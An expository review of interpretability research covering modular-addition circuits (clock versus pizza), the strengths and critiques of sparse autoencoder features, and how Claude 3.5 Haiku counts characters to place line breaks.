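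Those ten waves also define ten directions in the space of neuron activations. The researchers had to run the network to see what the directions represented. Along each direction, the activations followed cos w(a + b) or sin w(a + b), which explained between 93% and 98% of the variance. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of the variance. A formula with only five fitted coefficients explained 95% of the variance in the roughly 1.44 million logits, one for each combination of a, b and c.

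Ablations tested whether the network depended on this structure. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except these five lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.27, higher than the loss from random guessing (ln 113 ≈ 4.73). Replacing the 433 neurons with their polynomials raised the loss by only 3%.

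The three kinds of evidence agree, and the activation measurements cover every possible pair, so the explanation doesn't rest on a sample of inputs. It also helped to explain grokking, the sudden improvement in accuracy on unseen pairs. The five frequencies grew stronger between about epochs 1,400 and 9,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while that accuracy was still poor. It improved afterwards, as weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero, removed what the network had memorised. Barez and colleagues still present this work as recovering the learned algorithm.

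### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the clock and reported that similar networks use a different one. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply its inputs, as the clock's identities require. (Nanda and colleagues had found two attention heads that appeared to perform this multiplication.) The other had constant attention, which can only add or average the embeddings.

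The average of two points on a circle lies inside it:

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have averages on the same line through the centre. The network only needs to work out which line it is, as if finding the right slice of a pizza. For this it needs absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The pizza's scores have an extra factor:

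|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

In the example with p = 5, both 3 + 3 and 2 + 4 equal 1. The clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. The pizza gives it 1 for 3 + 3 but 0.31 for 2 + 4, because 2 and 4 are far apart on the circle and their average lies near the centre.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. Their first measure, "distance irrelevance", compares how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same a − b to how much it varies among all pairs. A value near 0 means the logit depends almost entirely on a − b, as it does in the pizza algorithm. Their second measure, "gradient symmetricity", compares how the logits respond to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. The two responses are identical in the pizza algorithm because it uses only the sum of the embeddings.

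| Network | Distance irrelevance | Gradient symmetricity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention (pizza) | 0.17 | 99.37% |
| Ordinary attention (clock) | 0.85 | 33.36% |

Zhong and colleagues also reduced the constant-attention network's embeddings to a single circle at a time. The pizza formula then explained 99% of the variance in its logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. When they varied the strength of attention between the two extremes, networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks needed stronger attention to use the clock algorithm. Some networks seemed to combine the two. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings. The others had lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

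### Three accounts of the hidden layer

Nanda and colleagues had identified what went into the MLP layer and what came out of it. To check the step in between, they ran the network on all the inputs and confirmed that the outputs fitted the trigonometric formula. Zhong and colleagues did the same for the pizza algorithm, whose MLP layer has to turn the half-angle w(a + b)/2 into the full angle w(a + b). They also sketched how a few absolute values could do this, using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, but the circuits in trained networks were more complicated. Exhaustive checks like these can show that a layer gives the right results without showing how hundreds of ReLUs produce them.

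One of the researchers later conjectured that the layer multiplies by way of squares, using the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

The product of two numbers equals a quarter of the square of their sum minus a quarter of the square of their difference. For example, 3 × 1 = 4²/4 − 2²/4. ReLUs can approximate the curve of a square with straight segments, so a network could multiply this way. But the idea came from studying other toy networks, and it turned out to be wrong for the network that researchers eventually worked out in detail.

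In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a constant-attention network with 512 neurons, trained to add modulo 59. Constant attention makes it the pizza type, unlike Nanda and colleagues' original network. They found a pattern in its weights that earlier work had missed. Each neuron has one main frequency and a phase φ, which is a shift along the wave. Apart from a factor that depends on a − b, the neuron's activation is ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)), and its virtual weight to candidate c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), so the output phase is twice the input phase. Within each frequency, the neurons' phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle.

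The sum over neurons therefore approximates an area under a curve. Each neuron contributes a thin rectangle, whose position is its phase and whose height is its activation times its output wave. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a + b − c)

where φ runs over a full circle. To see why, measure the phase from the peak of the first wave by setting θ = φ + w(a + b)/2. The second wave becomes cos(2θ − w(a + b − c)), which splits into a cosine part and a sine part. The sine part cancels because it takes opposite values at θ and −θ. What remains is cos w(a + b − c) times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ from −90° to 90°, where the ReLU is active, and this integral is ⅔. If the factor that depends on a − b is negative, every phase shifts by half a circle and the result is the same.

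Five neurons with phases 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288° are enough to show this for p = 5. For a = 2 and b = 4, the half-angle is 216°. If we leave out the common factor of 0.309 from the averaging, the activations are 0, 0.309, 1, 0.309 and 0. For c = 1, the output weights of the three active neurons are −0.809, 1 and −0.809, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The candidates c = 0 to 4 score 0.15, 0.5, 0.15, −0.40 and −0.40, which before rounding are exactly half the clock's scores. These five neurons give the right answer for all 25 pairs.

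In the trained network, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues also used the integral to prove an upper limit on this error without running every input, but that limit was much higher than the measured error, at 48% to 70%. They repeated the analysis on 151 networks with different random starting points. In 100 of them, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency. Among these 100, the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

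The analysis also explained why the clock formula fit this pizza network's logits better than the pizza formula did, accounting for 98% of the variance rather than 86%. Most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This wave supports the right answer when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, where the pizza method's scores are weakest. Reducing the embeddings to a single circle, as Zhong and colleagues did, removes the extra wave.

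The earlier researchers had identified the right features. The sines and cosines of a and b enter the computation and those of a + b come out, as the weights at both ends show. But knowing all of these features wasn't enough to explain why a neuron's output phase is twice its input phase, or why the phases need to be spread around the circle. Superposition didn't cause this difficulty. *An interactive introduction to grokking*, which explains a construction for a simpler network with no attention, notes that the generalising network has no superposition and that working out the construction was still not trivial.

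### Later tests of these accounts

Later work supports this description of the neurons. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons without attention to add modulo 23. Again, each neuron had a single frequency and an output phase twice its input phase. Together the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies, with phases spread evenly within each. They describe the result as a majority vote in which the errors of individual neurons cancel. They trace each neuron's frequency to its random starting weights, which contain a mixture of frequencies. The one that starts out strongest and with its phases best aligned outgrows the rest.

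*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same single-frequency neurons and aligned phases in a generalised version of the task. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) repeats the frequency ablations on networks trained with a different learning rule and finds that these networks also rely on a small set of input frequencies.

The phases for a and b don't have to match. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that they can be independent and random in each ReLU neuron, provided that the neuron's output phase is their sum. As the number of neurons grows, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1. *Interpreting modular addition in MLPs* had studied nearly the same formula in a trained network, where replacing over 90% of the neurons with cosine approximations left accuracy above 80%.

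The division into clocks and pizzas is more contested. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both carry out the same abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a way to recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each frequency in a network narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the right answer belongs to every group. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and experiments on several architectures supported this. This account covers more networks than the clock or the pizza, partly because it leaves out how the weights compute each step.

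Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and dispute that the clock occurs in practice. They examined hundreds of new networks and trained models that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both the supposed clock and pizza networks, the inputs to the neurons of one frequency formed the same filled disc, the shape produced by averaging points on a circle. Two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance.

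This is good evidence that the two networks give their neurons much the same information, but it doesn't remove the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the logits and gradients. Some of the conflict with Nanda and colleagues may come from measuring at different points. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found simple sums of waves in the neurons' values before the ReLU, while Nanda and colleagues fitted quadratic polynomials to the values after it. Applying a ReLU to a wave adds a component at twice the frequency, so products can appear after the ReLU even if there were none before it. The two attention heads that seemed to multiply waves are harder to reconcile with the disc, because they act before the neurons do.

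## Sparse features found in the activations of language models

Researchers could run the modular-addition networks on every possible input, and they knew from the start what the networks were computing. A language model has too many possible inputs to test, and nobody has a list of what it represents as it processes a text. A sparse autoencoder can be used without such a list because it learns its dictionary from the activations alone, and people work out afterwards what the entries stand for. Below, "feature" means an entry in such a dictionary unless otherwise noted.

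### What the dictionaries contained

Anthropic presented the 2023 results of its researchers Bricken and colleagues as evidence that there are "better units of analysis than individual neurons". Their dictionary had separate features for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. An evaluator who didn't know which units were features and which were neurons rated the features as much more interpretable.

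The features also did better in an automated test. A language model sees text that activates a unit and writes a short description of the unit, which a model then uses to predict where the unit will be active in other text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), an independent study of the method, also scored descriptions by the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

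Bricken and colleagues wanted each feature to have a good description, and they wanted changing the feature to affect the model in a way that fits that description. They also wanted the features together to account for much of what the layer does.

One of the most detailed examples in "Towards Monosemanticity" is a feature for Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the tokens in the training text were Arabic, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. They made up 25% of the tokens on which it was barely active and 98% of those on which its activation was above 5. The feature was not active on some Arabic tokens, such as the prefix "al-" (the equivalent of "the"), but a different Arabic-script feature was active on exactly those tokens.

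No neuron was nearly as specific to Arabic as the feature. Only one neuron had any Arabic among the 20 texts that activated it most strongly, and it appeared in just one of them. The neuron whose activity correlated best with the feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so anyone studying the model neuron by neuron would have missed the feature.

Bricken and colleagues recognised that an autoencoder trained only on activations might find structure in the text that had nothing to do with how the network works, so they intervened on the network. Subtracting the Arabic feature from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value, the model switched to Arabic script instead of continuing to count. They also trained a second transformer from a different random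 starting point, and its dictionary had a feature whose activations correlated with the original's at 0.91.

They picked these examples because each was easy to check. They took no position on whether networks are really made of features or features are just a convenient description after the fact.

The method also works on much larger models. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) recounts how Anthropic researchers applied the method in 2024 to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, using dictionaries of up to about 34 million features. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and in images as well as text. When the researchers set a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum activation and asked for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store, the model's answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the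 bridge".

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Critics of the method distinguish between features of the activations, which are units that describe a layer's activations compactly, and features of the model, which are the variables that the model's later steps use. They worry that an autoencoder trained on a single layer will find features of the activations that often differ from the features of the model. Small networks show how this can happen.

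Suppose a network takes in two numbers, x and y, and outputs x + 2y. In all its data, the point (x, y) lies on a circle of radius 1. The network doesn't use this fact, and would compute x + 2y just as well for points off the circle. But an autoencoder trained on (x, y) can use it. With 36 features whose directions are spaced 10° apart, it can approximate any point on the circle using a single active feature, with an error of at most 0.087. Someone who inspected these features would find that each is active on its own short arc, and might conclude that the network divides the circle into arcs.

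Text contains far more regularities than a model of limited size can learn to use, and many of them remain in the activations whether or not the model uses them. Some curves in the activations look meaningful, such as the ring formed by the days of the week in GPT-2. But even when a model uses a curve, it may divide it differently from the autoencoder, more finely where its later steps need precision.

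The next example is a set of coloured shapes: red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. As with the traffic signs earlier, an autoencoder will favour compounds such as *red square* over separate entries for *red* and *square*. To see whether the compounds are also right about the network, let colour be c (red is +1, blue is −1) and shape be s (square is +1, circle is −1), and consider two possible next layers:

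Network P: y = c

Network Q: y = ReLU(c + s − 1)

Network P uses colour and ignores shape. Network Q outputs 1 for red squares and 0 for everything else. The activations (c, s) are the same in both networks, so an autoencoder would learn the same four compounds from either. But *red square* is a feature of the model only in Q. Adjusting the sparsity penalty doesn't help, because any setting that gives the right dictionary for one network gives the wrong one for the other.

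In the last example, ten neurons approximate x² for x between 0 and 10. They compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1), and so on up to ReLU(x − 9), and the output is

y = ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2) + … + 2 ReLU(x − 9)

For x = 3, this gives 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. For x = 2.5, it gives 6.5, close to the true value of 6.25. The network's output depends only on the activations' component along the direction (1, 2, 2, …, 2), the list of output weights. Nothing in the activations makes this direction stand out. If we change the output weights to 1, 6, 12, 18, and so on up to 54, the network computes cubes at whole numbers instead, with the same activations.

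In this network, anyone can read the direction off the output weights. Finding the directions would be harder in a layer where 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions, each using ten neurons, because the average neuron would take part in 20 functions. An autoencoder could find many directions related to each function, and people might give them plausible labels, even if none is the direction the next layer uses.

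### Whether interventions settle the question

To see whether a model uses a feature, we can intervene on it, as Bricken and colleagues did. This is certainly better than relying on labels, but in the small networks the results need careful interpretation. Removing almost any direction from (x, y) changes x + 2y, even if the direction is one of the arcs that play no part in the network's computation. In network P, removing *red square* from a red square turns the activations (1, 1) into (0, 0), and the output falls from 1 to 0. We would expect this result if the network used the *red square* feature, but it doesn't use it.

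Researchers can detect this mistake and distinguish the two networks by comparing the effects of removing related features. Removing *red circle* from a red circle also lowers P's output by 1, so P's output depends only on colour. In Q, removing *red square* lowers the output by 1, and removing *red circle* has no effect. The evidence for the Arabic feature is stronger than a change in output alone would be, because the change was specific to Arabic script.

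Defenders of autoencoders also reply that a translation into human concepts is useful even if the model divides things up differently. Someone who knows the effects of all four compounds can work out that P responds to red. Critics answer that this argument would defend neurons as well. Neurons describe a layer's activations perfectly, and one could in principle regroup them into the model's features by studying what later layers do with them, but people wanted the dictionary to do that regrouping. Still, four features with readable labels are far easier to regroup than hundreds of neurons that each mix several meanings.

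Another option is to use more information about the network when choosing the units. Transcoders do this to some extent, because they learn from a layer's output as well as its input, but they can have the same problems. If a layer rotates the circle in the earlier example, a transcoder that imitates the layer can still divide the circle into arcs. Other researchers have tried decomposing the weights directly.

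### Autoencoders trained on random networks

If much of the structure in activations comes from the text, an autoencoder should find interpretable features even in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of language models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the activations that pass from one layer to the next, both in the normal models and in three random versions:

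- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with random numbers in place of all its weights, matched to the mean and variance of each original weight matrix;
- the same, except that the model kept its trained vectors for tokens.

In a control, the trained model received a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so no word had a consistent representation.

A language model described 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. The model was then given passages with some tokens highlighted and used a feature's description to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correct highlighting above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance.

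In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, while the control stayed near chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of random and trained networks with similar accuracy. Heap and colleagues repeated the experiment in two of the models with ten times as much text and got similar results. The description score did not always distinguish a poor autoencoder from a better one. In the one-billion-parameter model, a dictionary much smaller than usual reconstructed the activations clearly less accurately, but the descriptions of its features scored about as well.

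The features themselves suggest an explanation. One in an untrained network was active on the word "papers", and one in a randomised network on "small". Even a random network represents each token consistently, and a layer of random weights W needn't destroy that structure. If the activations are a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero, then

Wx = (WD)z

The output is a sum of new directions, weighted by the same few strengths z. ReLUs complicate this, but in small experiments, random networks with ReLUs seemed to preserve the sparse structure or even increase it. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these two effects matters more in language models.

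Training did make a difference that didn't show up in the average scores. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, and some features, such as one for economic development and growth, were active on many tokens while still fitting their descriptions. In random models, features were mostly active on one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues stress that autoencoders may well find learned features in trained models, but that high description scores aren't enough to show it.

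Some earlier comparisons favoured trained networks more clearly. The scores that Bricken and colleagues used distinguished their one-layer transformer from a random one, and Heap and colleagues likewise found a larger gap in small models than in large ones. The Arabic feature also responds to many different tokens, unlike most features of random networks. The intervention tests don't have the same weakness as the description scores, because a random network makes no sensible predictions that an ablation could disrupt.

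### Same data, different dictionaries

If an autoencoder recovered the model's own list of features, training it again should produce the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on an MLP layer of Pythia's 160-million-parameter model. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both and varied only the random starting weights.

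Like the hidden units of the XOR networks, dictionary entries have no meaningful order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair them up. They used an algorithm that finds the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Each feature has one direction that determines when it is active and another that it contributes to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the features once by each direction, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

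By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. When Paulo and Belrose trained seven more, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, shared 30%.

Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an average of 0.72. The algorithm paired it with a feature that responded to short groups of characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. Shared features had better descriptions on average, but any single run seems to miss some interpretable features that another run would find.

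In these experiments, the overlap between dictionaries shrank as the dictionaries grew. If each dictionary is a sample from one much longer list of true features, the overlap should eventually grow as the dictionaries approach the length of that list. The list may therefore be far longer still, or it may not exist. Paulo and Belrose favour the view that the activations can be usefully divided up in many ways. Longer training did increase the overlap, so some of the disagreement between dictionaries may come from stopping training early.

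The type of autoencoder also affects how many features are shared between runs. Most of these dictionaries used the TopK rule, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Earlier studies of GPT-2, using smaller dictionaries with ReLUs, had found that over 90% of features were shared between runs. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty are more stable. Bricken and colleagues used that penalty, which may help explain why their Arabic feature had such a close match in a second model.

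However, stability wouldn't prove that the features belong to the model. Every run on the coloured shapes could find the same four compounds even if the next layer were network P.

### Larger dictionaries and features that split

The size of the dictionary also affects which features appear. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, that split into three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature in a dictionary of one million features became two in a dictionary of four million and eleven in one of 34 million. Anthropic compared changing the number of features to adjusting the resolution at which people view the model.

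Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that dictionaries of different sizes differ in more than resolution. They compared eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Their method, called stitching, inserts a feature from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already covered that information and the combined one counts it twice.

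In GPT-2, features of a larger dictionary with a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in a smaller one tended to reduce the smaller dictionary's error when added to it, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Other features of the larger dictionary could replace features of the smaller one. Some of these resembled several features of the smaller dictionary at once, which suggests that they were combinations rather than finer divisions of a single feature.

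The coloured shapes show why larger dictionaries might tend to learn combinations. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary needs six entries for the separate properties or nine for the combinations. With 100 of each, it needs 200 or 10,000. A dictionary large enough to include the combinations can describe each object with one active entry instead of two.

Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary, to see whether they were sums of simpler parts. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. These parts often resembled features in smaller dictionaries. Leask and colleagues conclude that autoencoders don't find a canonical set of units, meaning a unique and complete set whose units can't be divided further. They suggest trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing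 whichever suits the task.

This doesn't show that the model uses *scientist* and *Germany* instead of *Einstein*. It may use all three. Suppose a model represents 1,000 animals in a space of 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. One part of the model uses the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, and another uses furriness to work out whether someone with allergies should leave the room. Animals and attributes are then both features of the model, but one dictionary can't contain them all with their full values. The animals alone add up to the full activation vector, and so do the attributes, so together they would add up to twice that vector. A dictionary of only animals makes the furriness computation look like a tangle of connections to hundreds of animals, and a dictionary of only attributes likewise makes the elephant lookup look like a tangle of connections to many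 attributes.

Some researchers object that an elephant in this model is just a sum of attributes, so the attributes are the real units. That is a reasonable description of how the model stores the animal, but it is less helpful for explaining the part that looks up elephant facts, because a single connection then has to be described as fifty.

Another argument for compound features is that they sort inputs into cases. Software testers often divide a program's possible inputs into classes that the program should treat alike, then test each class instead of every input. Formal verification uses case analysis similarly. If a network treats all red squares alike, and does the same for each of the other three kinds of object, four checks cover every picture, whether or not the network has a variable for colour.

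At the extreme, every input is its own case. Researchers first checked the middle step of modular addition this way. A very large dictionary might approach this extreme, with a separate feature for each item in its training data. Even that would suit facts that a language model can only memorise one at a time, such as celebrities' birthdays.

Case analysis requires researchers to verify that the network behaves uniformly within each case, and it can't be used to predict behavior outside those cases. For example, if the input is a purple square with c = 0.2, someone who knows that network P outputs c can predict 0.2, but someone who has checked only the four original cases can't predict the output.

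### Coffee and coffins

Ronge and colleagues tested how well individual features match their labels. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model, and existing autoencoders for all 32 layers, with about 32,000 features per layer. A language model had already written a label for each feature. They first tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results, then looked for cases in which those results did not hold.

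The basic results held up. A feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and its activation rose steadily over four groups of sentences increasingly related to coffee. Amplifying it changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. Suppressing it removed coffee from a sentence about a Swedish breakfast. More abstract features also changed the model's output, including one for regret and mourning that turned a cheerful opening about summer into a sad one.

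A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" responded to the token "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model the start of a sentence about a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature's activity and effects both concerned the same string of letters, so the mistake was in the label. Ronge and colleagues still count it against the method, because the aim was to find human concepts rather than character sequences. Another feature, supposedly for exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also responded to exposure in photography.

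Labels were also a poor guide to how features differed. Layer 18 had five features related to coffee, with labels that mentioned wine, cafés or cultural significance. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to fit each label and compared how strongly the five features responded, after adjusting for their different scales. The feature with the matching label had the strongest response for only two of the five lists. The feature labelled "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not respond to the word "coffee" by itself but did respond to "cup of poison". A feature in layer 15 labelled as being about climate change was active on over 96% of all tokens.

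The effect of steering depended on its strength. Amplifying a tennis feature by a coefficient of 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a coefficient of 2 produced tennis. With a feature for the health effects of coffee, the model named coffee as its favourite drink at a coefficient of 5 and hot tea at 6, and its grammar began to break down at 8. A feature for pigeons made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird at every reported strength.

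These are hand-picked examples, and Ronge and colleagues don't estimate how common such failures are. They argue that even a few easily found failures matter if people want to rely on features for safety. For that purpose, they recommend asking how changing a feature affects the model's output, and how reliably one can predict that effect, before asking what the feature represents.

One of Anthropic's measurements on Claude 3 Sonnet supports this order. Anthropic used each feature's connection to the output to estimate its influence on a prediction, then compared the estimate with the effect of removing the feature. The estimate correlated with that effect much better than the feature's activation did, and automatic labels are based on activation alone.

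## A model that counts characters to decide where a line ends

Many of the features described so far track whether something is present in text, such as Arabic script or coffee. A number is harder to fit into a dictionary because it can take many values. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters since the last line break.

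Haiku needs this count to continue text with a fixed line width, as in old emails or court rulings. If we wrap the Gettysburg Address to 40 characters per line, the first line is "Four score and seven years ago our" and the second is "fathers brought forth on this continent,". The first line has 34 characters and would have 42 with the next word, while the second has exactly 40, so a reader could work out that the limit is 40 or 41. But a language model receives tokens without their lengths. It has to learn how long each token is, add up the lengths, estimate the limit from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. When the researchers wrapped prose to widths between 15 and 150 characters, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

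### Ten features on a curve

The researchers started with a dictionary of 10 million features. They had trained it with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Ten of the features tracked the character count. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, so two features were active for most character counts. The ranges grew wider at higher counts.

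They then averaged Haiku's activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150, and looked for the directions in which these 150 averages varied most. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variance. In these six dimensions, the averages formed a twisting curve that looked like a helix in the first three. Reconstructing the activations from the ten features alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' own directions.

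The counts lie along a curve, even though a linear regression on the activations predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. Similarly, height alone tells you which step of a spiral staircase you are on. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a straight line would work badly because keeping 150 counts distinguishable would require far larger activations at one end than at the other. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take up 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions is a compromise between these two options.

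To test whether Haiku uses this subspace, the researchers removed it from an early layer. Predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. In another test, the prompt had a limit of 50 characters per line, and its last line had reached 42. The next word, "aluminum." with its space, needs ten more characters, so Haiku breaks the line. At the last two tokens, in three neighbouring layers, the researchers replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. This changed whether Haiku predicted a break, and replacing only the six-dimensional part of the activation was enough to do so.

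### Comparing the count with the width

The activation at each line break represents the width of the line that just ended, on a curve much like the one for the character count. An attention head compares this width with the current count. It multiplies the current activation by one weight matrix and the activation at the earlier line break by another, and the inner product of the results determines how strongly the head attends to that line break. Gurnee and colleagues describe "boundary heads", whose matrices rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads therefore attend to the line break when the current line is nearly full.

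A simplified version with circles shows why the bend matters. Suppose both numbers lie on a circle at 2° per character, and the head rotates the counts forward by 16°, or eight characters. For width k and count i, the score is

cos(2° × (k − i − 8))

With a width of 50, the score is 1 at 42 characters and 0.72 at 20. With a width of 150, it is close to −1 at 50 characters. If the width and the character count lay on straight lines instead, the head could only multiply them and rescale the product. That product would be 2,100 for the nearly full line (50 × 42) and 7,500 for the line with 100 characters left (150 × 50), so no threshold would work for every width.

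The peak in this example is broad, and extra dimensions allow a sharper one. Haiku also uses several boundary heads with different offsets. One head gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, but the summed outputs of three heads distinguish values across the whole range. Later in the model, the space remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a classifier built from this boundary scored 0.91, where 0.5 is chance.

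The researchers also used this account to find a way to make the model miscount. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@" in listings of code changes, where it can mark a new starting point for the count. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt drew these heads' attention away from the line breaks and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried had only a moderate effect, and strings that drew more attention away from the line breaks tended to affect the prediction more.

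### One quantity or ten features

Gurnee and colleagues see the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of the same object. The features give approximate local coordinates, because the strengths of the two active features indicate a position between them. Without these strengths, ten features that each overlap with their neighbours could separate at most 19 ranges, averaging eight characters each.

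The curve gives a shorter description than the features mainly for what the heads do. If ten features represented the character count and another ten the line width, each boundary head would have 100 virtual weights between the two sets, and three heads would have 300. With curves, each head has an offset, so three numbers describe most of what the three heads do. Describing the curve itself takes more numbers, since its 150 average points have 900 coordinates in the subspace, while the directions of the ten features have 60. A formula can shorten the curve's description, as sums of simple waves explained at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of best-fitting directions. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length of the feature description a "complexity tax".

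The geometric description also led to a correct prediction that the list of features didn't imply. A head's output can't curve more than its inputs do, so after finding one boundary head, the researchers expected to find others that supplied the missing curvature, and they did.

But they doubt they would have found the curve without the features. Their first attempts, using only probes and interventions, failed because they didn't know which quantities to look for or where. The features were also confusing at first, because dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and their roles became clear only on text wrapped to known widths. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that automatic labels for similar features in open models often miss their role in counting.

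It is also unclear whether ten is the right number. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into similar ranges. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the division is in some sense canonical, and suggest that the start of the line anchors it naturally. But they also found three features for the same range of about 20 to 45 characters. One was active at all line widths, another mostly on long lines, and the third mostly near the limit.

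Dictionary features divide other curves less neatly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways for a dictionary to represent a curve. A small group of features can span the whole subspace and be active together everywhere on the curve, or many features can each cover a short stretch. In practice, they found that dictionaries use a fragmented mixture of the two. This could explain why dictionaries differ between training runs, since many sets of features can cover the same curve. They conclude that interpretability should treat geometric objects, as well as directions, as basic units.

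### The weak and strong feature hypotheses

Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes two hypotheses about features, meaning the variables in a network's computation. The weak hypothesis is that some or many features are directions in the network's activation space, and the strong hypothesis is that all or nearly all of them are. Smith considers the weak hypothesis well supported and the strong one much more speculative, because finding many features that are directions doesn't show that the rest are too.

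The line-breaking study supports the weak hypothesis. In the researchers' analysis of the aluminum prompt, the most influential feature is a single direction that is active when the next word would exceed the limit. Its two main inputs are a feature for saying "aluminum" and a feature for approaching the end of the line, and this step does not seem to require a curve.

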